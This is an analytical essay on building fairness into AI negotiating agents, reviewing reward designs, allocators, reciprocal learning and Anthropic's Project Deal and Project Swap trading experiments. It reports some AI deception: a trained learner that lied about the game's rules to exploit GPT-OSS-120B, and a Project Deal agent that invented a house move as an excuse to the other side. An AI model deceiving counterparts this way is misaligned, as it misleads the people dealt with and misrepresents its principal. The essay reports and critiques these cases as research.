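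The reported timing also conflicts with the paper's training schedule. Jadhav and colleagues report that the sellers' profits converged around round 4,500 and credit the score for fairness between sellers, but the schedule doesn't add that score to the reward until round 6,000. They also describe an initial period of training on profit alone until about round 2,000, when λ₁ should already have reached one half. Either they used a different schedule from the one in the paper or something else caused the changes.

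Even with these problems fixed, the baseline would show only what happens without a fairness term, not what a simple formula would have achieved. A penalty on the difference between the sellers' profits needs no language model and would be harder to misjudge. Jadhav and colleagues argue that such rules are brittle when market conditions change. They could test this by changing the costs or the number of sellers after training and comparing the penalty with the language model method.

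### An allocator with no side

A fairness reward is easier to use when the trained system is not one of the parties. In *FAIRFORMER*, Mascioli, Goyal and Chakraborty (2026) trained a neural network to divide indivisible items among many people. The network takes a table of how much each person values each item and assigns each item to a person. It has no opponent and no profit of its own to balance against fairness, and the people cannot refuse the allocation.

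Its training objective is the average logarithm of what each person receives,

(1/*n*) × (log *v*₁ + log *v*₂ + … + log *v*ₙ),

where *v*₁ is the value of the first person's items to that person and *n* is the number of people. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the values, so the division that maximises this sum also maximises the product of everyone's gains, the standard that Nash proposed. Raising one person from 1 to 2 counts as much as raising another from 10 to 20, which steers the network away from leaving anyone with almost nothing.

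During training, the network can assign fractions of an item, so the program can calculate how a small change would affect the objective, whereas a bargaining agent has to discover this by trial and error. After training, each item goes to the person with the largest fraction. A short repair step then checks for anyone who would still prefer someone else's bundle even with one item removed from it, and gives that person the item whose transfer raises the product most.

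Mascioli and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 random problems with 10 to 60 people. The table compares one version of the network with simpler methods. The product column uses the geometric mean of people's values, which ranks divisions in the same order as the product.

| Method | Share of the best possible product | Share of the best possible total |
|---|---|---|
| FairFormer with repair | 96.8% | 95.8% |
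| Each item to whoever values it most, with repair | 93.9% | 93.6% |
| People take turns choosing | 93.7% | 92.3% |
| Items to people nobody envies, swapping bundles when needed | 79.3% | 79.0% |

The network comes close to the best possible result and also does well on the total, which its training did not reward. Taking turns, which needs no training, scores only about three points lower on both measures. A fairness objective therefore works well for a neutral allocator that knows everyone's values, but this problem is much simpler than bargaining.

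### Enforcing fairness when the deal is made

Singh (2026), in *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support*, doubts that training can do the job and applies fairness rules when the system recommends a deal. The system advises two people who are dividing three items. It starts with random numbers for what each person will gain, scaled so that all three items together are worth 1, and refines them in 200 steps. At each step, a correction pushes the gains *u*₁ and *u*₂ in the direction that reduces

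max(0, *b*₁ − *u*₁) + max(0, *b*₂ − *u*₂) + max(0, *k*₁ − *u*₁) + max(0, *k*₂ − *u*₂) + 0.5 × |*u*₁ − *u*₂|.

Here *b* is what a person could get without a deal, and *k* is a "security level", which for three items is the value of the person's two favourites. The last term penalises inequality. The program then recommends the actual division whose gains are closest to the refined numbers.

Singh concludes from earlier studies that developers can't rely on training signals alone to produce fair results. This is right if it means that training signals can't guarantee fairness, since a trained agent can behave differently with a partner it has not met. There is little evidence for a stronger claim. Of the three studies Singh cites for this conclusion, only the one by Lewis and colleagues found uneven results. By Singh's account, the agents in the other two, including those of Chawla and colleagues,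 reached nearly even splits.

The uneven results came from an agent rewarded only for its own points, so they can't show that a fairness reward fails. Singh reports that this reward increased inequality 28-fold, from 0.009 with imitation to 0.257. Each number matches the difference between the agent's and its partner's average scores in the 2017 experiment, divided by the sum of those averages. Two players can have equal averages even if every deal is very uneven, for example if they take turns winning 10–0. Both numbers also come from games against the imitation agent. In games with people, the agent rewarded for its own points scored lower than its partners.

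Singh also added a fairness penalty during training and found that changing its weight made no difference. In the published formula, however, the penalty depends on the training examples, not on the model's output. Nothing the model learns can change the penalty, so it could not have had an effect at any weight.

No system in the comparison learned from a working fairness reward. A proper test would compare an agent trained on its own gain minus a penalty for inequality with an agent trained only on its own gain, with the fairness constraint applied to its deals. The measure would be how often each agent reaches a fair deal with partners neither has met.

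The constraint is less reliable than the headline results suggest. For human conversations about dividing food, water and firewood, Singh reports an average combined shortfall from the two security levels of 0.008, compared with 0.397 for the Nash bargaining solution. However, Singh scored the system on the refined numbers and the Nash solution on real divisions. To reach both security levels, each camper would need their two favourite items, which is impossible when there are only three. A person's two favourites are worth at least two thirds of the total, so the refined numbers must add up to at least 1.32 on average, while the best real division averages about 1.10. The system's real divisions averaged 1.07, so their shortfall was at least 0.26.

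A program could enforce fairness more simply here by discarding every division that is too uneven and recommending the one with the highest product among the rest. Three items allow only eight divisions, and listing them all took 0.05 milliseconds, compared with about 350 milliseconds for the refinement. Every deal the program recommended would meet the fairness standard, as long as the stated values are true.

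A strict rule sometimes rules out every possible deal. Suppose two campers both value food at 5, water at 4 and firewood at 3. The most even division gives one of them 7 points and the other 5, a gap of 2 out of 12, or about 0.17. Singh's tolerance is 0.15, so a strict constraint would leave them without a recommendation, although both would probably prefer 7–5 to nothing. A penalty would allow the deal but deduct a little from its score.

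### What each design has to know

All of these methods compare what the parties get, so they all need information about more than one party's payoff.

| Design | What it needs to know | Source in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality penalty of Fehr and Schmidt | both payoffs, in comparable units | the experimenter sets the payments, and everyone knows the rules |
| Fairness reward of Zhang and colleagues | whether the two payoffs are equal | the rules of the game |
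| Language-model judge of Jadhav and colleagues | profits, costs, prices and unmet demand | the simulation's records |
| Allocator of Mascioli and colleagues | every person's value for every item | random numbers |
| Constraint of Singh | both people's values and what each could get without a deal | the dataset, with the value of no deal set to zero |

A penalty or fairness score requires both sides' payoffs only during training, when the developer can assign them. Once the agent is in use, the penalty or score is no longer calculated, and the agent has to guess what a deal is worth to the other side from what that side says and offers. An allocator or a constraint requires the payoffs for every new deal.

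Some of the information a fairness score needs may exist in records. An energy market can meter how much each household sells, and a company may be able to document its costs. But no record shows what a household would have been willing to pay, or how much someone wants the family piano, so the system would have to ask.

As with the arbitrator in the rice sale, people can gain by giving false answers. In the three-item example, the highest product gave A the first item and B the other two, for 6 and 5 points. Suppose B, whose true values are 5, 2 and 3, claims that the items are worth 7, 0 and 3. The highest product of the declared values gives B the first and third items, which raises B's true gain to 8 points and lowers A's to 3. The repair step of Mascioli and colleagues would leave this division alone, because A would no longer prefer B's items if the first item were removed.

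Singh tested whether a system could detect such false claims by reading the conversation. In the human negotiations, reading the dialogue did not measurably improve the total value of the recommended deals. Singh then built an artificial test in which people's declarations sometimes swapped their two favourite items while the dialogue gave the true order. Reading the dialogue raised the true total value by 0.008 to 0.015, on a scale where all the items together are worth 1 to each person. This is not evidence that the system had learned to detect false declarations, because the improvement did not grow steadily with their share and appeared even when every declaration was true.

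## Fair agents facing exploiters and other standards of fairness

An agent rewarded partly for the other side's gain can lose out to an opponent rewarded only for its own, even when both tell the truth. A company that sees its fair agent lose may replace it with a selfish one. If every company does the same, fair agents disappear, even though all the companies might have earned more if they had all kept them.

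Piche and colleagues measured such losses in a game called Trust-and-Split, in which two language models divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. Each model gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 points to the model with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each model sends one message, and then both claim a number of coins at the same time. If the claims total more than ten, the program divides the coins in proportion to the claims. Both models see the hands and claims before the next round.

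If the models always leave the coins to whoever has the winning hand, each averages 50 points per round. If both always claim everything, each gets five coins, worth 50 or 5 points, and averages 27.5. Piche and colleagues trained greedy agents on their own points and cooperators on the sum of both players' points. The table shows the average points per round for the agent named on the left.

| Agent | Against a cooperator | Against a greedy agent |
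|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 49.9 | 17.5 |
| Greedy agent | 50.6 | 27.5 |

The greedy agent earned more against both opponents, so a company that looked only at its own points would choose it. But two greedy agents earned little more than half what two cooperators earned.

The cooperator has a reason to tolerate a greedy opponent because it is rewarded for the sum of both agents' points. Together they earned 68.1 points, while two greedy agents earned only 55. Becoming greedy too would therefore lower the cooperator's own reward, unless doing so changed what the opponent did later. A reward with an envy term, as in inequity aversion, would give the agent a reason to resist.

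### Refusing just often enough

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes that an agent should accept less than its fair share only if the other side also ends up with less than it would get from a fair deal.

In his example, two players could earn 12 points each by cooperating for four rounds, or 8 each by never cooperating. One player demands a deal that would give it 14 and the other 9. The other player would do better by accepting 9 than by refusing and getting 8, but opponents who know that a player accepts 9 have no reason to offer it more. If the demanding player instead sincerely believes that 13 to 11 in its favor is fair, the two could settle on 11 for that player and 10 for the other. Both would earn more than 8, but the demanding player would earn less than the 12 it could get from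 an even deal, so it gains nothing from its different idea of fairness.

In *Ultimatum Game*, Yudkowsky (2016) applies this to take-it-or-leave-it offers by having the responder refuse unfair ones at random. In the pie bargain, if an even split is fair and the proposer keeps a larger share *x*, the responder accepts with a probability just under 0.5/*x*. For a proposer who keeps 0.6, *Probabilistic Negotiation* gives this probability as slightly less than 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than the 0.5 it would get from an even split. If the probability were exactly 5/6, the proposer would expect 0.5 from either offer and might as well make the unfair one.

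The next table applies the rule to $10 and compares the results with the human acceptance rates in *Ultimatum Game*. The rule's figures are upper limits, except in the first row.

| Offer | Accepted under the rule | Proposer expects | Responder expects | Accepted by people | Proposer expects from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 83% | $5.00 | $3.33 | 79% | $4.74 |
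| $3 | 71% | $5.00 | $2.14 | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 63% | $5.00 | $1.25 | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 56% | $5.00 | $0.56 | 20% | $1.80 |

People punish low offers much more harshly than the rule does. A selfish proposer facing them would also do best to offer half, but would earn only 6 cents more than by offering $4.

To see what a purely self-interested learner would do, suppose the responder accepts any demand *x* above one half with probability

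(0.5 − 0.1(*x* − 0.5)) / *x*.

The proposer's average reward is then 0.5 − 0.1(*x* − 0.5), which is 0.49 for a demand of 0.6 and 0.48 for 0.7. The responder always accepts demands up to one half, so for those the reward equals the demand. The average reward therefore peaks when *x* is 0.5, and the learner does best by offering half even though its reward counts only its own share.

The learner may take a long time to find this out, because a demand of 0.6 earns either 0.6 or nothing, and its average is only 0.01 below what an even split earns. The learner would need more than 2,000 attempts at that demand before the gap reached twice the standard error. If the responder accepted only two thirds of the time, about 30 attempts would be enough, but more deals would fail. Training that uses only the ranks of rewards could miss the penalty, since ranks don't show how much reward a failed deal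 loses.

#### Commitment

A responder that refuses loses what it was offered, so one whose reward is its own share would learn to accept every offer if its refusals had no effect on later ones.

The rule works only if proposers can predict that the responder will follow it. In Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists*, a responder who refuses a $4 offer 17% of the time relies on a reputation for following a known algorithm. A developer could build that reputation by publishing her agent's acceptance rule or letting other developers test it.

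But other developers can commit their agents too. Suppose one programs a responder to refuse anything below $9. A proposer that takes the best deal available will offer $9 and keep $1, which rewards the developer for building a stubborn agent. Yudkowsky suggests offering the $9 at most 55% of the time, so that the stubborn responder averages less than $5. He would not apply this to things nobody designed, such as a field with a poor harvest, because refusing the grain would not change the yield. He acknowledges that nobody has formally derived a solution to the problem of which side commits first.

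#### False claims and lost deals

Under the rule, a proposer gains nothing by falsely claiming that 60% is its fair share, because it gets that share at most five times in six and so averages no more than half. The responder treats sincere proposers the same way, so it doesn't have to judge whether a proposer is lying.

However, the rule does not protect against lies about facts. If the rice seller overstates his limit and the buyer believes him, an uneven price looks like an even split to her and she always accepts it. Yudkowsky's post assumes that the agent knows which outcome is fair, but the agent can't know this without knowing the surplus.

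The penalty also depends on what a refused proposer can do next. If it can make the same offer to another customer, it will eventually keep its 60% and lose only some time. In the post's similar example about paperclips, selling a buyer fewer clips at an unfairly low price doesn't punish the buyer if they can get the rest from another seller on the same terms.

A few responders who readily accept low offers can also make such offers profitable, even if most responders refuse them often enough to deter the proposer. In an example from *Ultimatum Game*, most responders accept $3 out of $10 with 70% probability, so the proposer earns an average of $4.90 by offering them $3. Other responders accept it with 90% probability, which raises the average to $6.30. If the proposer can't tell the two kinds apart and more than one responder in 14 is of the second kind, it earns more by offering everyone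 $3 than by offering everyone $5.

When two sides sincerely disagree, the refusals destroy value without correcting anyone's behaviour. At a 60–40 split, at least one deal in six fails and the responder averages at most 0.33 instead of 0.40. Yudkowsky accepted some loss because Stuart Armstrong had already proved that no bargaining solution can both avoid waste and give agents no incentive to lie about their preferences.

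### Learning to return good treatment

Piche and colleagues tried to solve the problem by changing how agents learn. Their method, Advantage Alignment, leaves the game's payoffs unchanged, so each agent still earns only its own points.

They began with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families played against themselves. The games were Trust-and-Split, the division of hats, books and balls without discussion described earlier, and a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of the dilemma, each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns nothing.

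Training led to mutual greed in Trust-and-Split and the prisoner's dilemma, just as it did in the division of hats, books and balls. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models had been more cooperative before training. In Trust-and-Split, the trained models told each other the truth about their hands and then claimed all the coins, so honest messages did not lead to an efficient division.

#### How the method assigns credit

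The program plays a group of games with the same random draws, such as the same hands in Trust-and-Split, so the results differ only because of what the players did. For each round, it calculates each player's advantage, which is the player's points from that round onwards minus the average in the other games of the group. Later points count for less.

Ordinary training credits an agent's choices in round *t* with the agent's own advantage, *A*ₜ. Advantage Alignment credits them with

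*A*ₜ + βγ*B*ₜ × (γ*A*ₜ₋₁ + γ²*A*ₜ₋₂ + …),

where *B*ₜ is the opponent's advantage, γ is the discount on later points and β sets the strength of the added term. The sum in brackets measures how well the agent has done so far, with recent rounds counting most. The algorithm then applies the credit to every token the agent wrote in that round.

Suppose β is 1 and γ is 0.9, and in the second round the agent makes a generous claim that gives it an advantage of −0.2 and its opponent 0.5. If the agent's advantage in the first round was 0.8, the added term is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.72, or about 0.32. The total credit is about 0.12, so the generous claim becomes more likely. If the first-round advantage was −0.8, the total is about −0.52 and the claim becomes less likely. The agent therefore learns to be generous after rounds that went well for it and to stop after rounds that went badly.

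The formula follows from the assumption that opponents choose an action more often if they expect to gain more from it. An agent that returns good treatment gives its opponent a reason to keep treating it well. An earlier algorithm, LOLA, modelled the opponent's learning directly, but the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for large language models.

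Changing the learning rule here is much like changing the reward. The opponent's points are not part of the agent's payoff, but they affect the credit used to train it. In effect, training gives weight to the opponent's gain, as a reward that included the opponent's welfare would, except that the weight turns negative after the opponent treats the agent badly. The developer needs both players' rewards during training, but the finished agent does not.

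#### Payoffs against other agents

Piche and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model eight times on each game. The model played half of its training games against earlier versions of itself. In the table, a reciprocal agent is one trained with Advantage Alignment. The first number in each pair belongs to the agent named first.

| Pairing | Hats, books and balls | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
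| Reciprocal and reciprocal | 109.8–109.8 | 41.6–41.6 |
| Reciprocal and greedy | 82.0–86.5 | 26.2–30.0 |
| Reciprocal and cooperator | 134.0–102.7 | 44.9–37.1 |
| Greedy and greedy | 82.5–82.5 | 27.5–27.5 |

The greedy agents gained little from the reciprocal ones. By contrast, a program that always cooperated earned only 68.3 in the game with hats, books and balls, while its greedy opponent earned 141.7.

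By these numbers, greedy agents would not necessarily replace reciprocal ones. Against a reciprocal opponent in Trust-and-Split, a company would earn 41.6 with a reciprocal agent and 30.0 with a greedy one. Against a greedy opponent, it would earn 26.2 with a reciprocal agent and 27.5 with a greedy one. If these were the only two types and they met at random, reciprocal agents would earn more once they made up about 10% of the population. In the other game, 2% would be enough. A population made up entirely of greedy agents could still persist, because the first company to switch would earn slightly less.

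This calculation may be too favourable. Piche and colleagues paired agents from the same training run, so their results do not show how two reciprocal agents trained by different companies would do together.

The reciprocal agents also took advantage of programs that always cooperate. Two such programs would earn 127.5 each playing each other in the game with hats, books and balls, but one earned only 102.7 against a reciprocal agent. The method taught agents to respond to retaliation, and these programs never retaliate.

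#### Training an opponent to exploit it

For a harder test, Piche and colleagues kept one agent fixed and used ordinary reinforcement learning to train another to maximize its own points against it. The first target was GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model, set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the learner had begun to exploit it, sometimes by misstating the rules. When the learner held scissors against rock, it told the larger model that scissors beat rock, so the learner valued the coins more and the larger model should claim fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. A single run against GPT-5 nano had a similar result after about 150 steps.

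When the target was a reciprocal agent, the learner cooperated instead, because cooperating earned it the most. The learner's reward function was the same in both tests, so this is the best evidence here that opponents can teach a selfish agent to deal fairly.

Piche and colleagues offer no guarantee that the learner couldn't have found a weakness with more training, and it might have. The game also makes retaliation easy, because both sides see the true hands after every round and then play again. A customer who buys a used car once has no later deal in which to retaliate, and may never learn what the seller knew.

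The training is not yet reliable. In Trust-and-Split and in the game with hats, books and balls, two of the eight runs produced greedy agents. When Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on another model, Olmo 3, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text. Without the added term, every run produced greedy agents. But if β is too large, an agent can increase the added term by doing badly itself.

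### Fair agents that cannot agree

Refusal and retaliation require an agent to recognise unfair treatment, which is hard when reasonable people disagree about what is fair. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* examines what happens when separate companies train agents on different standards of fairness. It expresses each standard as a welfare function, a formula that scores an outcome by what every player gets.

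Its simplest game is a version of Bach or Stravinsky. Two players each choose a composer and earn points only if they choose the same one.

| | Player 2 chooses Bach | Player 2 chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 chooses Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Bach has the higher total, 5 against 4. Stravinsky is better for the worse-off player, who gets 2 instead of 1. If the players choose between them by tossing a coin that both can see, they average 3 and 1.5 points. The product of those averages is 4.5, compared with 4 for either composer, so the coin toss is best by Nash's standard.

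Suppose player 1 cares about the worse-off player and player 2 cares about the total. Player 1 chooses Stravinsky, which would give it 2 points instead of 4, and player 2 chooses Bach, which would give it 1 instead of 2. Each chooses the result that is worse for itself, but their choices don't match, so both get nothing. A more generous reward would not help them.

Welfare functions can still rule out some demands. If two players could get either 15 and 10 points or 1 and 11 points, no impartial standard would favour the second outcome, so a player who insisted on it could not claim to be following a different idea of fairness.

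#### Training partners and strangers

The researchers trained agents in four games and compared how well they did with their training partners and with agents from other runs. Some agents used a form of tit-for-tat, in which an agent learns a cooperative policy that maximises a chosen welfare function and switches to a punishing policy when its opponent departs from the cooperative one. Other agents used LOLA and had no stated welfare function.

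Agents usually cooperated with strangers in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a similar coin-collecting game, where there is only one obvious way to cooperate. In repeated Bach or Stravinsky and a second coin game, where standards of fairness can conflict, they did somewhat worse with strangers trained on the same welfare function and much worse with strangers trained on a different one.

LOLA agents also clashed in repeated Bach or Stravinsky. Different training runs settled on different composers, so agents that cooperated with partners from their own run failed with agents from other runs. Agents that take account of an opponent's learning can therefore still disagree about which fair outcome to choose. Piche and colleagues tested reciprocal agents only with partners from the same run, so their tests could have missed this problem. Agreement may be easier in Trust-and-Split, since both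 players get the same average when they leave the coins to whoever values them most.

The second coin game shows how punishment can make a disagreement about fairness worse. The players earn the largest total if they always collect a shared coin together, but one player benefits more than the other. A standard that also counts inequality lets the other player sometimes take a coin of its own. The tit-for-tat agents classified some of these moves as cheating and punished them, although the opponent was following an impartial standard.

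#### Accepting more than one standard

The proposed remedy is a norm-adaptive policy, which can follow different standards in different circumstances. The researchers gave the tit-for-tat agent a list of acceptable welfare functions instead of one. If its opponent seems to be following a different standard, the agent picks again at random from its list. It punishes only behaviour it can't explain in this way. In repeated Bach or Stravinsky, coordination failed only when the two agents' lists had no standard in common.

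An opponent can exploit this flexibility. An agent that accepts either composer will end up with Stravinsky if its opponent accepts nothing else. The next table shows the long-run average points in Bach or Stravinsky, ignoring the rounds players spend finding a match.

| | Player 2 accepts either | Player 2 insists on Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 accepts either | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| Player 1 insists on Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

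Each player gains by being stubborn if the other is flexible, but both get nothing if both are stubborn. A company therefore has a reason to shorten its agent's list if it expects flexible opponents, and to lengthen it if it expects stubborn ones.

The researchers prove that some of this tradeoff is unavoidable. Suppose each standard leads to a stable outcome, in which neither player can gain by changing its policy alone. When the players follow different standards, each can then earn no more than the lower of its payoffs in the two outcomes, here 2 for player 1 and 1 for player 2. If player 1 could earn more than 2 by following its Bach policy against an opponent's Stravinsky policy, Stravinsky would not have been its best response. An agent flexible enough to beat this limit against a range of opponents no longer follows a stable policy, so some opponent can exploit it.

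Refusing at random could make stubbornness less profitable. If player 2 considers the coin toss fair and player 1 insists on Bach, player 2 could go along with Bach just under three quarters of the time. Player 1 would then average just under 3 points, no more than it gets from the coin toss. Player 2 would average only about 0.75, so it would lose a lot by denying player 1 the extra point.

All of these agents knew each other's payoffs and chose from a short list of standards that the researchers had written. In a real negotiation, an agent would first have to work out whether its opponent has a different idea of fairness or is only pretending to.

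### Selfish rewards and responsive opponents

Chang had already found in 2020 that the same selfish reward could produce different behavior against different opponents. His agents were small neural networks that exchanged offers without words. They divided three issues worth 1, 2 and 3 points to the agent and 3, 2 and 1 to its opponent. An agent's reward was its own points, or −1 if the two sides had not agreed after 20 rounds. The fair result by Nash's standard was 4 points each.

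Some opponents lowered their demands on a fixed schedule, whatever the agent did. The agent learned to wait for their concessions, and its two best versions averaged about 5 of the 6 available points. A simple tit-for-tat opponent matched the size of the agent's concessions but ignored what the agent valued. The agent's offers to this opponent shifted towards keeping its own two most valuable issues, which would give it 5 points and the opponent 3.

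A more sophisticated tit-for-tat opponent also estimated which issues the agent valued and made its counter-offers as attractive as possible. The agent learned to reach a deal with it after about four moves, with each side getting about 4 points. But only the agent could accept offers in these games, so the opponent had proposed every deal. The even result is therefore partly due to the opponent's design.

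When two learning networks bargained, the one receiving offers learned to let some talks fail, although both sides lost a point when this happened. The one making offers then conceded more. Chang compares this with simulations by Nowak and colleagues, in which selfish players took over the population unless everyone could see which offers a player had refused before. When they could, players who offered and demanded fair shares took over.

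The reward and the opponents influence different parts of an agent's behaviour. Where opponents could see greed and respond to it, they were the main reason selfish agents shared. With the same selfish reward, agents exploited GPT-OSS-120B but cooperated with a reciprocal agent, and Chawla and colleagues found that a selfish agent's training partner mattered at least as much as a fairness term. But where the other side could not respond, selfish agents had no reason to hold back, and even reciprocal agents took extra from cooperators. A developer who wants her agent to treat a trusting or one-time customer fairly therefore has to put that aim into its training, because the agent will not learn it from the customer's reactions.

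## Agents that trade for people: Project Deal and Project Swap

The person or firm an agent bargains for is its principal, who may not want the agent to be fair to the other side at the principal's expense, even if the developer does.

In two experiments, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had AI agents trade on behalf of its own staff. The researchers varied which model acted for each person and what instructions it received. They did not vary the reward used in training, so the results show how current agents trade but not which reward made them trade that way. The stronger and weaker models may also differ in size, training data and other ways, so a gap in their results can't be attributed to a reward function.

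### Four copies of one market

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees in San Francisco, each with a $100 budget, let Claude buy and sell belongings for them for a week in December 2025. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The answers shaped the agent's instructions. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals on Slack without consulting anyone.

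The researchers ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model, represented everyone. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only one of the four markets, an all-Opus one, was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the owners then met to exchange the goods. Participants answered a survey before learning which market was real and how the four differed.

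The table compares the two models. The *p*-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the models were equally good.

| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price of the same item when selling | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price of the same item when buying | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

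The median item sold for $12, so $2.68 is more than a fifth of a typical price. In one case, a Haiku agent sold a broken folding bike for $38, while an Opus agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65.

These two price effects nearly cancel when both sides have the same model, so the harm comes from unequal representation. Anthropic reports an average price of $24.18 when an Opus seller faced a Haiku buyer, compared with $18.63 between two Opus agents. The $5.55 gap exaggerates the Haiku buyer's disadvantage because the two averages cover different goods. For the same item, a buyer represented by Haiku instead of Opus paid $2.45 more. Even that figure may be too high, since the agents chose their own deals and Opus may have been better at finding good ones.

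A higher price only moves money from the buyer to the seller. Extra deals could make both better off, but Opus may have won some of its extra deals at the expense of people with Haiku. Giving everyone the stronger model did not clearly increase trade. The real market, where everyone had Opus, produced 186 deals, while the other three markets averaged 199.

### Instructions and what people noticed

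One participant asked his agent to be nice because it would be dealing with his coworkers, and another told his to negotiate hard and start with low offers. Claude read the interviews to identify the aggressive instructions. Items from aggressive sellers sold for about $6 more, but these sellers had also asked for about $26 more. After the researchers accounted for that, the difference shrank to about $1, too little to distinguish from zero. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more, which could also be chance.

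This evidence is weaker than the comparison between models, because the researchers assigned the models at random but the employees chose their own instructions. People who asked for tough bargaining may also have had different goods or valued them differently.

Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage. Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. But an average near the middle doesn't show that people thought the deals were fair. If they had rated half of the deals 1 and the other half 7, the average would have been 4. The average distance from 4 would better show how fair people thought the deals were.

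The survey also asked participants to rank the four sets of purchases and sales. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku one. In a group this small, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The survey therefore found no clear sign that people noticed a difference, but it could have missed a moderate preference. Real customers would find it harder to notice than these participants, who saw all four results side by side, because a customer sees only one result and doesn't know what another agent would have achieved.

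The researchers did not score the agents' honesty. While two agents were arranging for an employee to spend a day with a colleague's dog, one apologised for a slow reply and invented a recent move to a new home as the reason. Anthropic suspects that the agent was imitating a person online. It is hard to see what the agent could have gained, but it made a false statement to the other side in its principal's name.

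Another agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. It had judged his taste well, but nobody had told it about the snowboard he had.

### Trading books with little information

A more controlled sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), focused on how accurately agents could predict their principals' preferences. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for them. The goal was for everyone to go home with a book they would enjoy. Participants also ranked ten books so the researchers could compare each agent's ranking with its principal's.

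The agent and its principal agreed on which of two books was better 61% of the time. Ten books make 45 pairs, so an average agent got about 27 right, compared with 22 or 23 by guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. It is still a weak basis for choosing between two books. The researchers found that the market fell short mostly because agents lacked information about their principals, not because they traded badly.

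They then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. As in Project Deal, the model made more difference than the instructions. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish news article, reports that 201 people took part. Half of the agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half were told to also make sure that everyone got a book they liked. The ruthless agents did better by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Switching an agent from Haiku to Opus improved its result by six times as much, or about 0.12.

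Project Swap is better evidence than Project Deal that telling an agent to bargain hard gains little, because the experimenters chose the instructions. But the two experiments are not independent, since both used the same company's models and staff. The small effect of a ruthless instruction also doesn't mean that a selfish reward would have a small effect. Training the cologne buyer on its own savings more than tripled its share of the surplus. That experiment measured something different in a different game, but it shows that training can change an agent far more than the ruthless instruction did, with its effect of 0.02.

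In other settings, ruthlessness may even backfire. Michelle Vaccaro, now at Harvard Business School, ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, such as over employment and rental contracts. Colliander reports that the warm, empathetic agents consistently did better than the cold, ruthless ones.

### Taking a worse book

According to NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, some of the cooperative agents in Project Swap sometimes accepted a less preferred book so that every participant would receive one. This could be seen as fair dealing or as an agent's failure to serve the person it represented.

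The concession makes the division fairer by the standard that favours the worst-off party. Someone who gets her third choice instead of her second loses a little, while someone who would otherwise have got nothing gains a lot. The concession also involves no lying or exploitation of the other side.

Whether it was fair to the principal depends on what she had agreed to. These agents were following instructions from the experimenters, not the participants. A participant who joined the office book swap so that everyone could enjoy a summer read would probably have approved, but one who badly wanted a particular book might not have, and a ranking does not record how much she wanted it. In Project Deal, by contrast, the employee who told his agent to be nice chose that himself, so the agent would have represented him well by bargaining softly.

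The concession is harder to judge because the agent has limited knowledge of its principal's taste. If its ranking is right about 61% of pairs, she would prefer the lower-ranked book in some of the other 39%, and giving up the higher-ranked one might then be no loss to her. The agent could also misread her taste and give up the book she most wanted. The researchers could settle part of this by showing participants each concession and asking whether they would have authorised it. An agent could do the same before closing the deal.

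### Agreements that leave value behind

A concession isn't always necessary, because the parties can sometimes change the terms so that both do better. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents find such deals. Its benchmark, AgenticPay, contains 160 tasks in online shopping, food delivery, ride-hailing and apartment rental. Agents negotiate a price along with terms such as delivery speed, return policy or lease length. Each side has private values for these terms, and a deal requires both to propose identical contracts.

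Suppose a buyer values a phone at $100 and the seller's cost is $60. Express delivery is worth another $30 to the buyer and costs the seller $10. Whatever the price, their gains add up to $40 with standard delivery and $60 with express delivery. The $60 is the maximum joint surplus, *Z*. Dividing each side's gain by *Z* gives *r*_b for the buyer and *r*_s for the seller.

| Contract | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | *r*_b | *r*_s | *r*_b + *r*_s |
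|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard delivery, $80 | $20 | $20 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Standard delivery, $99 | $1 | $39 | 0.02 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Express delivery, $100 | $30 | $30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Express delivery, $129 | $1 | $59 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The sum measures efficiency, the fraction of the possible gain that the parties achieved. Comparing the two numbers shows how evenly they divided it.

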